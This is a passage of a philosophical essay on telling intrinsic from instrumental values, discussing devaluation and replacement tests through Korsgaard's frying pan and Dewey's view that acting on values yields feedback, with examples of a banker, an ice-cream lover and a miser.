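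Greenberg's answer is fair, but he could have gone further. Most people in his survey reported several intrinsic values, and it would be surprising if none of these ever helped another. Honesty, for example, helps people keep their friends. To show that someone doesn't value honesty for its own sake, the critic would have to show that the person would stop caring about it if it no longer helped with anything else. The critic also suggested guiding behaviour by survival, ethics, and what is beautiful or interesting, which look very much like ends themselves.

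Some cases make the two kinds of value harder to separate. Korsgaard suggested that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sake, but only on condition that they are useful. One of her examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Suppose a cook loves hers but would throw it out if the bottom burned through. By the devaluation test, she valued it only for frying. But if she would also refuse to swap it for a plain pan that fries just as well, she values more than its usefulness, and the devaluation test doesn't detect this. An agent classifying a value should therefore try replacing the thing with something equally useful, as well as taking its usefulness away.

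### What happens to the feedback problem

The argument that reality gives no feedback on intrinsic values depends on the premise that someone who values a thing for its own sake relies on no causal claim. Dewey would say that she relies on one as soon as she acts on the value, because she expects to find the consequences acceptable. Suppose the banker goes back to sea for its own sake and doing so ruins his marriage. He then has a reason to reconsider, even though he never valued the sea as a means to a happy marriage.

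A defender of the argument can reply that the banker has a reason to stay ashore, but no reason to think that being at sea isn't good in itself. That is correct, and whether being at sea is good in itself remains an open question. But when the banker decides how to live, he has to judge a way of life as a whole, and he can get feedback on that judgment without knowing exactly what each part is worth.

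He will still need to tell ends from means when the package disappoints him. Lactose-free ice cream solved the problem for the woman who couldn't digest lactose because she wanted the taste. If she had wanted ice cream made the way her grandmother used to make it, the substitute would not have helped, and the pills might have been a better solution. She can learn from Dewey's test that something has to change, but she has to know which parts she values for their own sake to know what she can change without losing what she cares about.

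Dewey's method also works only for someone with more than one value. If the miser cared only about gold, he would have nothing else to judge it by, so no consequence could count against it. But he probably also dislikes being cold. When he sits shivering in winter because he won't spend a coin on coal, he could start by comparing the value of keeping the coin with the value of being warm.
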